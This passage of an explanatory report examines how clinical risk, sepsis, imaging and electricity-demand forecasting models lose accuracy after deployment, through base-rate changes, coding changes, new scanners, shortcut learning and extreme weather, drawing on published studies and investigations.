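A longer record comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. Its Care Assessment Needs model estimates which of more than five million veterans in primary care will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Developers fitted the model to 2016 records, and the VA began using it in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with deaths and hospital admissions by the following March.

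Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the positive predictive value was 18.3% for the 2016 scores but fell to 15.7% for 2019 and 14.3% for 2020. They estimate that this decline meant 18,288 more false positives in 2020 than in 2016.

Their figures suggest that almost all of the fall is a base-rate effect. The model flags the tenth of veterans with the highest predicted risk, however healthy the group is, and the share of veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model identified about 48% of those veterans at both the start and the end, and its AUROC stayed stable. With the same sensitivity and the same share flagged, the lower outcome rate alone would reduce the positive predictive value to about 14.4%. Removing the inputs that had changed most and refitting the model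 did not make the decline smaller, as expected if the outcome rate was the main cause.

The extra false positives matter to the VA whatever their cause, because several of its offices use the flagged group to track whether high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither died nor were hospitalized within 90 days rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for the 2020 scores. The predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated for the veterans at highest risk.

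### When the hospital changes its codes

A hospital may start describing its patients differently even if the patients stay the same. In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which assigns a code to every diagnosis. In *AI Gone Astray*, the technical supplement to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues tested how such a change affects sepsis models. They used the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019.

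Epic and another vendor, Dascena, do not publish their models, so the researchers built imitations from the known lists of inputs. The Epic imitation used more than 40 kinds of data, including diagnoses, laboratory results and medication orders. The Dascena imitation used only age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. The researchers built each imitation as both a recurrent neural network and a logistic regression, trained both versions on patients from 2008 to 2010, and tested them on later patients without retraining.

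| AUROC by period | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Vital signs and age, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
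| Vital signs and age, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up close to chance. It had learned only the old codes and could not use the new ones, so a patient with diabetes would in effect have looked like one without it. Without the codes, the network lost much less accuracy. The codes had contributed almost nothing to begin with. When the researchers mixed all the years for training and testing, the AUROC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. Developers commonly test models on mixed years, but such a test could not have revealed the problem because the training data already contained both sets of codes.

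The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the new codes, so they do not explain its decline. Epic's first sepsis model was also a logistic regression, so the worst figure in the table, 0.525, comes from the imitation that resembles it less. None of these figures measure the vendors' own products, which a hospital might have retrained.

Yang and colleagues also found that in the later years, clinicians took fewer microbiology samples to test for infection during a patient's first ten hours in intensive care. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, under which the recorded onset of sepsis depends on when doctors order these samples. The average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a change in the recorded onset times used to score the model, rather than a change in the patients.

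*Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites an example from critical care records, in which a new record system in 2008 coincided with sudden falls in the AUROC of models that predict death. Finlayson and colleagues warn that even a routine update of a record system can redefine a variable that a model uses. Payment rules can have a similar effect. Documented sepsis diagnoses rose when hospitals could earn more for treating sepsis than for other causes of death.

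### Seven hospitals in Toronto

The letter by Finlayson and colleagues also gives the example of a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A detectable level means something different once a laboratory can measure much smaller amounts. Researchers checked for such an effect in Toronto and did not find one, though the warning is plausible.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven hospitals. They built a neural network that predicts, every 24 hours, whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 inputs include laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. To simulate deployment, they trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on records from 2019 to August 2020. They looked for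 shifts in the data by comparing the model's outputs for different groups of patients, which can be done before anyone knows which patients died.

The researchers detected no shift when two of the hospitals adopted the more sensitive troponin test in 2015. But they detected shifts at another hospital when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. In these hospitals, how often doctors ordered a test seems to have mattered more than how the laboratory performed it. The AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease and, after the change in BNP tests, by 0.26 among those with diseases of the nervous system.

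Models also did worse when they were trained at community hospitals and used at academic ones, but those trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals. The researchers suggest that this difference may be related to the larger number of nursing home patients at community hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic with the time before it, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown.

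Subasri and colleagues then tested ways to repair the model. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both types of hospital, but adding more and more community hospital data made the model worse at academic hospitals. For changes over time, retraining when the monitoring system detected a shift worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The most successful version of this retraining used the previous 60 days of records. Training the model for too long made it lose what it had learned earlier.

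It is unclear how much retraining helped during the pandemic. The article reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over a model left unchanged, but this is probably a misprint, because the original model already scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main patient groups and an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The finding that retraining helped is more credible, though it comes from a simulation in which no doctor acted on the predictions. The researchers acknowledge that retraining could create feedback loops in live use.

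### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Retraining changes the product, and so do the updates vendors release to add features or correct faults. Even a good update can cause trouble if a hospital keeps its old settings. Epic's second sepsis model was clearly an improvement on the first, but it needed much higher thresholds, so a hospital that left its threshold at 6 would probably have received far more alerts than it wanted.

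There is little public evidence on how often updates do harm. Recalls give a partial picture of what goes wrong after devices reach the market. In the US, a recall may mean that the maker corrects a product in place, for example with a software patch. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls when each pairing of a device with a recall number is counted separately. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to a delay or loss of function.

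Makers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance. According to Lee and colleagues, this is about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), which does not require prospective tests on people. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found that, among 903 devices, those with no information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' numbers.

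The high number of recalls in the first year suggests faults present at launch more than drift. The data cannot show how many recalls were due to updates. They exclude software changes that the maker did not label as a recall, so a company could introduce a fault in one version and remove it in the next without appearing in the count. They also exclude hospital models that never went through FDA clearance.

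### A surgical navigation system after an AI update

Doctors use the TruDi Navigation System to track their instruments during sinus operations. In 2021, about three years after the system went on the market, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to it. A Reuters investigation, published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports the FDA received before and after the update.

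The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the update, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for instruments inside a patient's head. In one reported case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

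Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit also claims that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the AI, or the system as a whole, and any injury.

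Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, which is a good reason to investigate. The increase doesn't measure the risk per operation, because the number of operations may also have grown. The FDA cautions that such reports are often incomplete, that it may receive several about one event, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. It is also uncertain which part of the system was at fault. Acclarent said the new software identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the doctor. The reports mostly concern the position of the instruments, which the tracking equipment could get wrong even if the AI worked properly. Investigators would need logs from the operations and error rates per operation for the old and new software to separate these explanations.

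Another case in the same investigation shows that a reported failure is not necessarily a confirmed fault. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed abnormal rhythm, and that some of the other reports came from problems with displaying data. It declined to explain each case in full, so these findings rest on the company's judgement of its own product.

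### How common the decline is

No one knows what share of hospital models become less accurate after they enter use. Researchers are more likely to examine a model after something has gone wrong, and hospitals rarely publish their routine checks. A review cited by Healthcare Brew concluded that AI programs with strong evidence from before launch "frequently" do worse in varied clinical settings. But that finding is about the move from testing to practice, and a model can do worse in a new hospital from the first day without declining afterwards.

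Several models have stayed stable. The VA's model had no significant decline before the pandemic, and Duke's Sepsis Watch ranked patients in Ohio well several years after its training data ended. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a model that predicts whether lung cancer patients will die within a year of diagnosis, using only information available at that point. Tested on patients from a later period, it had an AUROC of 0.840 and remained well calibrated without adjustment. The researchers built it from cancer registry data, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a hospital's live data feed.

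The cases suggest that models are more fragile when they rely on what staff do, such as ordering a test or entering a code, than when they rely on measurements of the body. The imitation sepsis models only partly fit this pattern, because the neural network based on vital signs barely declined but the logistic regression with the same inputs lost 0.047.

Some shifts also reverse. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that one institution had fewer planned operations and sicker surgical patients during the first wave. After the second, the mix of patients was almost back to what it had been before the pandemic. The scores at the Pennsylvania cancer clinics also began to recover towards the end of 2020. Parikh and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider retraining their models on pandemic data, but a model retrained only on patients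 from April 2020 could have fit poorly by the autumn.

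## Imaging models in clinics unlike the test sites

Imaging models can depend on a hospital's equipment and habits, even though an image seems to measure the body more directly than orders or diagnosis codes do. The pixels also depend on the machine, its software, the light in the room and how a technician positioned the patient. A change in any of these can cause a model to make errors even if a doctor would see the same disease in the picture.

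### How developers build and test an image classifier

The usual design is a convolutional neural network. It passes small filters over the image in many layers, so that the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to larger shapes, and the last layer produces a number *p* between 0 and 1. Developers train the network on labelled images by adjusting the filters to reduce a penalty, typically

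−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 if the label says disease and 0 if it does not. For an image with disease, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. Any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label lowers the penalty, whether or not it has anything to do with the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a common method in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on chest X-rays from 70% of the patients, shrinking each image to 224 by 224 pixels. They used another 10% of the patients to choose settings and the last 20% for testing. The test images in such a split are new to the network but come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images.

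Test sets also tend to leave out unreadable images, which clinics still have to deal with. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk (2018) tested Google's eye-screening model on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all good enough to grade.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if doctors find it late. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, and its accuracy was above 90% in earlier tests.

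*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the model in eleven clinics. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses. Google's developers had designed the model to reject any image below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable results. In the clinics, where nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, it rejected more than a fifth of the images.

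At first, the study protocol required every patient with a rejected image to see an eye specialist at another clinic on another day. For some patients this meant losing a day's work. Some nurses could see no sign of disease in the images the model had rejected, and they spent time retaking or editing photographs. The clinics also had to upload each image to a remote server, and one nurse described a morning when a slow connection limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

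Rejecting poor images protects a model's measured accuracy, but someone then has to deal with the rejects. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) reports that the team changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a trip was necessary. The system also let nurses tell patients about a positive result at once, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

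The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the model's accuracy, probably the one later published as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). The published study covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked each image, and specificity was about 95% for both. So the model was accurate in live use, even though it had frustrated nurses in the same programme.

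The sites referred 31.5% of patients. That figure combines suspected disease with ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many trips were unnecessary. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, treats it as an open question whether instant results bring some of the expected benefits, such as more patients going to the specialist when they are told immediately that they should.

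Clinics outside Thailand also produce poor photographs. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that at Temple University in Philadelphia, pictures from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A silent trial in Thailand would have counted the rejected images before launch, but it would not have revealed the lost working days, because nobody would have sent patients elsewhere because of a rejected image.

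### Models that recognised the hospital

A model can also do well in a test by learning where an image came from, which researchers call shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues showed how this works using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

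A model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from these two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Separate networks correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from details such as the metal letters that technicians place on the film to mark left and right.

Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, using no information about their lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled data. About 91% of the pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the patients without pneumonia were from the NIH. In about 73% of random pairs of one case and one non-case, the case is therefore from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH, and the ranking gets all of these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and random guessing gets half of them right,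 which brings the total to about 86%.

The pooled test did not reveal this because it included both hospitals. Within each hospital, where knowing the source doesn't help, the same model's AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The 0.931 never measured how well the model found pneumonia within a single hospital, so the model did not really get worse in Indiana. A developer could have discovered this by scoring the two hospitals separately. The Indiana estimate is rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

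To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common in both halves, the model did about as well in Indiana as in the internal test. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one half, the internal test score rose but the Indiana score did not. This is good evidence that the difference in disease rates caused the inflated figure.

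In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined a more extreme case by rebuilding the kind of model that several groups had published that year. The COVID-19 images came from journal figures and websites, and the images without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital, so every difference between the sources also distinguished the COVID-19 images from the others. The model lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain.

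DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. Pasting in the left-right marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. They also point out that testing on outside data can miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both sets, for instance, a model could gain accuracy by recognising men, and an external test would not reveal it.

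Both experiments used a network design that is now old, and neither model was in clinical use. Newer commercial models train on far more varied images, but according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, more data does not necessarily help, and the problem is not confined to one kind of network. The paper offers software that checks and standardises X-rays before anyone trains a model on them. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial breast-screening model. According to a company executive, it had been trained on about 6 million images from over 100 sites. The model's scores still depended heavily on the make of the machine.

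### New scanners and old thresholds

A new scanner can change a model's scores without changing how well the model ranks patients. Suppose the scores of women without breast cancer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve 2.5 units higher, and a clinic recalls every woman who scores above 1.645. A new scanner with slightly different image processing then raises or lowers every score by 0.3.

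| | Old scanner | Scores 0.3 higher | Scores 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer recalled, per 10,000 | 500 | 893 | 259 |
| Cancers caught, per 100 | 80 | 88 | 71 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The upward shift nearly doubles the false alarms, which staff would notice. With the downward shift, the model raises fewer alarms but misses nine more of every hundred cancers, and those cancers could take months or years to be discovered.

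A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in a model's scores is realistic. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model on 115,973 screenings from 2015 and 2016 at five services in the UK's National Health Service. The model recalled 6.3% of the women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic machine. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two groups of women were alike, the difference in recall rates corresponds to a shift of that size.

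In 2023, the researchers ran the model silently at 12 screening sites in London, with a threshold based on the older data. After about two weeks, the model's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data.

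Kelly and colleagues attribute the overshoot to a change in the data between 2016 and 2023, which also affected the human readers. They noticed the overshoot because recall rates are available within days. Screening found only 73 cancers among the trial's 9,266 women, too few to show quickly whether the model was missing more of them. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, so a smaller shift would have been hard to see. The faulty threshold did not cause any woman to be called back.

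Blum and colleagues found larger differences in a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. They applied the commercial model to 22,673 past mammograms, first with one threshold for all machines and then with a separate one for each.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score (out of 100) | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
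| Cancers missed at that threshold | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at the separate threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Cancers missed at the separate threshold | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

The cancers in the table are those radiologists had found at screening. Separate thresholds reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% without increasing the number of cancers missed overall. But the model still missed about a quarter of the cancers on the Philips machines, even though Blum and colleagues chose each threshold using the same women they tested it on, which overstates the model's accuracy. The training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may need to stop using such a model on certain devices.

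The study also had to leave out 4,256 mammograms from a site whose machine was incompatible with the software for most of the period, and another 485 that the software could not process. As in Thailand, the accuracy figures cover only the images the model accepted.

Setting a new threshold normally requires images with known diagnoses, which take time to collect. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that doesn't need them. It adjusts the new scanner's scores to match the distribution of the old scanner's scores. For example, a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner is changed to the 90th-percentile score on the old one. Images from about 250 women were enough to make this adjustment.

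The researchers tested the method on a model whose threshold was set so that sensitivity equalled specificity on Hologic images. On three other makes of scanner, the AUROC held up, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. On an Italian-made machine in Hungary, the correction raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.295 to 0.651. A useless test scores 0 on this measure and a perfect one scores 1. On Siemens and GE machines the score barely changed, although the correction restored the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. A simulated software update that only sharpened the images also upset the balance suddenly, and the method corrected it.

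The correction depends on the new scanner's patients being similar to the old scanner's. If a hospital installs the machine in a clinic for women at high risk, their scores should be higher, and adjusting them to match the old scanner's scores would hide cancers. The correction also cannot help if the model ranks the new scanner's images badly, which seems to be part of the problem with the Philips machines.

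Recent models still have that weakness. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports substantial falls in AUROC when mammography models were tested on images from scanners outside their training data. Standard stress tests had suggested little change. Tests with images altered to imitate another scanner predicted the direction of the change in 96% of model-scanner combinations, but underestimated its size.

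Hospitals have begun to treat the scanner as part of the system they test. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation* of digital pathology tools classifies a new scanner model as a major change that calls for full revalidation. In the UK, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) set out to count the differences in settings between machines in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, using hospitals' routine quality-control images of a plastic test object.

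### How the mix of patients changes the result

Google's mammography model did best among women attending screening for the first time. It recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers. Among women with earlier mammograms, it found more cancers than the human readers but recalled more women. Its recall rate in this group was about 6.4%, compared with about 4.5% for the first reader, calculated by subtracting the first-time attendees from the overall figures. The same software would therefore reduce recalls in a new screening programme and increase them in an established one where most women are returning.

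The base-rate problem also affects software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be right in 95% of its alerts on a test set where half of the patients have a bleed, but in 27% on a ward where 2% do. Specificity may also fall, because routine scans include old bleeds and traces of surgery that can look like fresh blood.

A model's measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. Google's model caught 91% of cancers when Kelly and colleagues counted only those that radiologists had found at screening. When they added cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, it caught 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Many pilots are too short to count these later cancers.

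Some clinics want to use AI to rule out the patients with the lowest scores, so that no radiologist needs to look at their images. AUROC is a poor guide to which tool is best for ruling patients out. Suppose tool A scores 90% of cancers above every healthy woman but scatters the other 10% evenly among the healthy, for an AUROC of 0.95. Tool B scatters all the cancers evenly among the 40% of healthy women with the highest scores, for an AUROC of 0.80. A clinic that will accept missing 1% of cancers can rule out 10% of healthy women with tool A, but 60% with tool B. The lowest-scoring cancers limit how many women the clinic can safely rule out, but they account for only a small part of the AUROC.

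It also matters whether the AI and the radiologist miss the same cancers. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, consider a clinic that treats a patient as healthy if either the AI or the radiologist does. They prove, for several ways of modelling the two sets of scores, that the pair performs better when the scores agree more on patients with the disease and less on patients without it. If the AI dismisses 2% of cancers and a radiologist alone would find 88%, the pair finds 88% when the radiologist would have missed all the dismissed cancers anyway, and 86% when the radiologist would have found them all. On healthy patients, disagreement helps because the AI removes some of the radiologist's false alarms.

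*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulated various rule-out thresholds on 114,229 mammograms collected at one institution over 17 years. Only 864 came from women with cancer, so one percentage point of sensitivity represents only about nine women. *TRUST* (2026) criticises such frameworks for choosing a threshold only after training, when it can no longer influence what the model learns.

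### Breast screening trials with AI

The best evidence that imaging AI can work at scale comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with the commercial program Transpara. In the second group, the AI sorted the mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026), so at least one radiologist still read every image.

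The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment. This rate is a good test of missed disease because it does not depend on what the AI flagged. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 without (roughly 93). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, within a margin set in advance, but a difference of about 11 women is too small to prove that it was better. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers with AI and notes that the trial used version 1.7.0 of the software.

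A larger German study, described by the cardiologist Eric Topol, compared 260,739 women whose radiologists had AI support with 201,079 whose radiologists did not. The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed, but its size and routine setting make it a useful complement to MASAI.

Researchers in Spain let an AI dismiss low-risk mammograms by itself, so radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by almost as much, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

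In another comparison, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4% with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. Per 1,000 women, that is about one more cancer found and 12 more false alarms. General radiologists accounted for the improvement, while breast imaging specialists found no more cancers with the AI than without it.

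In the US, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so MASAI's comparison with two readers does not establish how the software would perform there. Two more large trials are testing Transpara, one with 140,000 women in Norway and one with 400,000 in the US.

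## Electricity demand forecasts in weather the models had not seen

Grid operators learn within a day how far off a demand forecast was, whereas a breast-screening programme may wait years to find out about a missed cancer. Grid operators can also test a model against thousands of past days, so they know how accurate it is in ordinary weather before they rely on it. Its accuracy in an extreme storm is much less certain, because the records may contain few similar days or none.

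### From weather forecast to power plant

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, and some power plants need many hours to start, so grid operators predict demand. They use the weather forecast, the calendar and recent demand. Cold weather increases electric heating, while weekends and holidays usually lower demand because offices and factories close.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, planned for the winter of 2022 with 24 regression models, one for each hour of the day, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). FERC is the US energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for the grid. In simplified form, each of TVA's models is

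demand = *a* + *bT* + *cT*₇₂ + calendar effects

where *T* is the temperature in the region's five largest cities, *T*₇₂ is an average over the past 72 hours that gives recent hours more weight, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the previous three years. The 72-hour average matters because buildings cool slowly, so the third cold day takes more heating than the first.

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes a more elaborate system. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Starting six days ahead, it receives hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations from three companies and gives more weight to the companies that have recently done better. Several models trained on three years of data each use the weather forecasts to predict demand, and a second weighted average combines their predictions. The software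 updates the demand forecast every hour. Staff correct the next day's forecast for the models' known biases, particularly around holidays.

Operators are hard to sort into those that use machine learning and those that use older regression. TVA's planning models are regressions, but PJM does not name the types of model it uses. S&P Global (2023) reports that the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, combines its own system with software from General Electric and Enverus. Software from another company, Itron, forecasts about 65% of peak demand across nine North American operators.

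The type of model matters most outside the range of the training data. Suppose demand is 100,000 megawatts (MW) at 40°F and rises by 1,000 MW for each degree of cooling down to 15°F, the coldest temperature in the training data. Below 15°F, it rises by 1,500 MW a degree because less efficient heaters supplement the heat pumps. A straight-line regression and a model made of decision trees, like Epic's second sepsis model, could be equally accurate on every day in the training data. At 5°F, however, demand is 140,000 MW. The regression predicts 135,000 MW, which is 3.6% too low. The tree model can hardly predict beyond the values in its training data, so it predicts about 125,000 MW, which is 11% too low.

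PJM uses its demand forecast in the second of two stages that determine which plants run. The first stage is a market that closes at 11 a.m. the day before, where utilities and traders bid for power and plants offer to supply it. The market reflects the demand that bidders expect, not PJM's forecast. Later that afternoon, PJM compares the result with its forecast and orders more plants to run if necessary, keeping the cost of starting and idling them as low as it can. If the forecast is too low, plants that start slowly stay off, and it may be too late to start them by the time the error becomes obvious. On the evening of December 23, 2022, PJM had about 3,000 MW of plants that needed more notice than it could give.

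### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern US between December 21 and 26, 2022. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the temperature dropped from 49°F to 7°F. Many operators try to keep their forecasting error at or below about 3%, but several had much larger errors during the storm. The table compares day-ahead forecasts with that day's peak demand.

| Operator and date | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error, as a share of actual demand |
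|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas), December 22 | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% |
| MISO (Midwest and parts of the South), December 23 | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6% |
| PJM, December 23 | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6% |
| PJM, December 24 | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2% |

SPP told S&P Global that its error was 9%. A MISO committee called its own error of about 5.5% "abnormally high".

The PJM rows come from PJM's own report, which gives smaller errors than press coverage did. A spokesperson told S&P Global that demand was 8% above the forecast on December 23 and 9% above it on December 24. The same article gives a peak of roughly 140,500 MW for December 23, which would be almost 11% above the forecast and is inconsistent with the 8% figure. The errors reported for December 24 may differ partly because they are based on different forecasts. Slides by Sotkiewicz on PJM's performance list a forecast from 5:45 a.m.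 on December 23 that was 8.6% too low for the following morning.

PJM's report is also inconsistent about demand on December 24. It mentions an evening peak of about 136,000 MW, probably by mistake, since it puts demand at only 120,183 MW in the hour before 5 p.m. The report's peak figures add back the demand that customers cut under contracts to reduce their use in emergencies. They do not seem to add back what the public saved after PJM asked people to use less electricity on December 24, so the true forecast error that day may have been slightly larger.

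FERC and NERC examined 64 forecasts by eight operators in the South and East, made one to four days ahead for December 23 and 24. Only eight of the 64 were too high. The mean absolute percentage error was 9.88%, but this figure cannot be compared with those in the table because it includes the earlier forecasts, which were generally worse.

New England's grid operator predicted its demand peaks accurately. Its spokesperson could not give a specific reason, but told S&P Global that New Englanders depend less on electricity for heating and that the cold there may have been less unusual. The operator had more trouble outside the peak hours because the Arctic air moved further east than expected. Its accurate peak forecasts are therefore weak evidence that it had a better model.

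### Extreme cold on a holiday weekend

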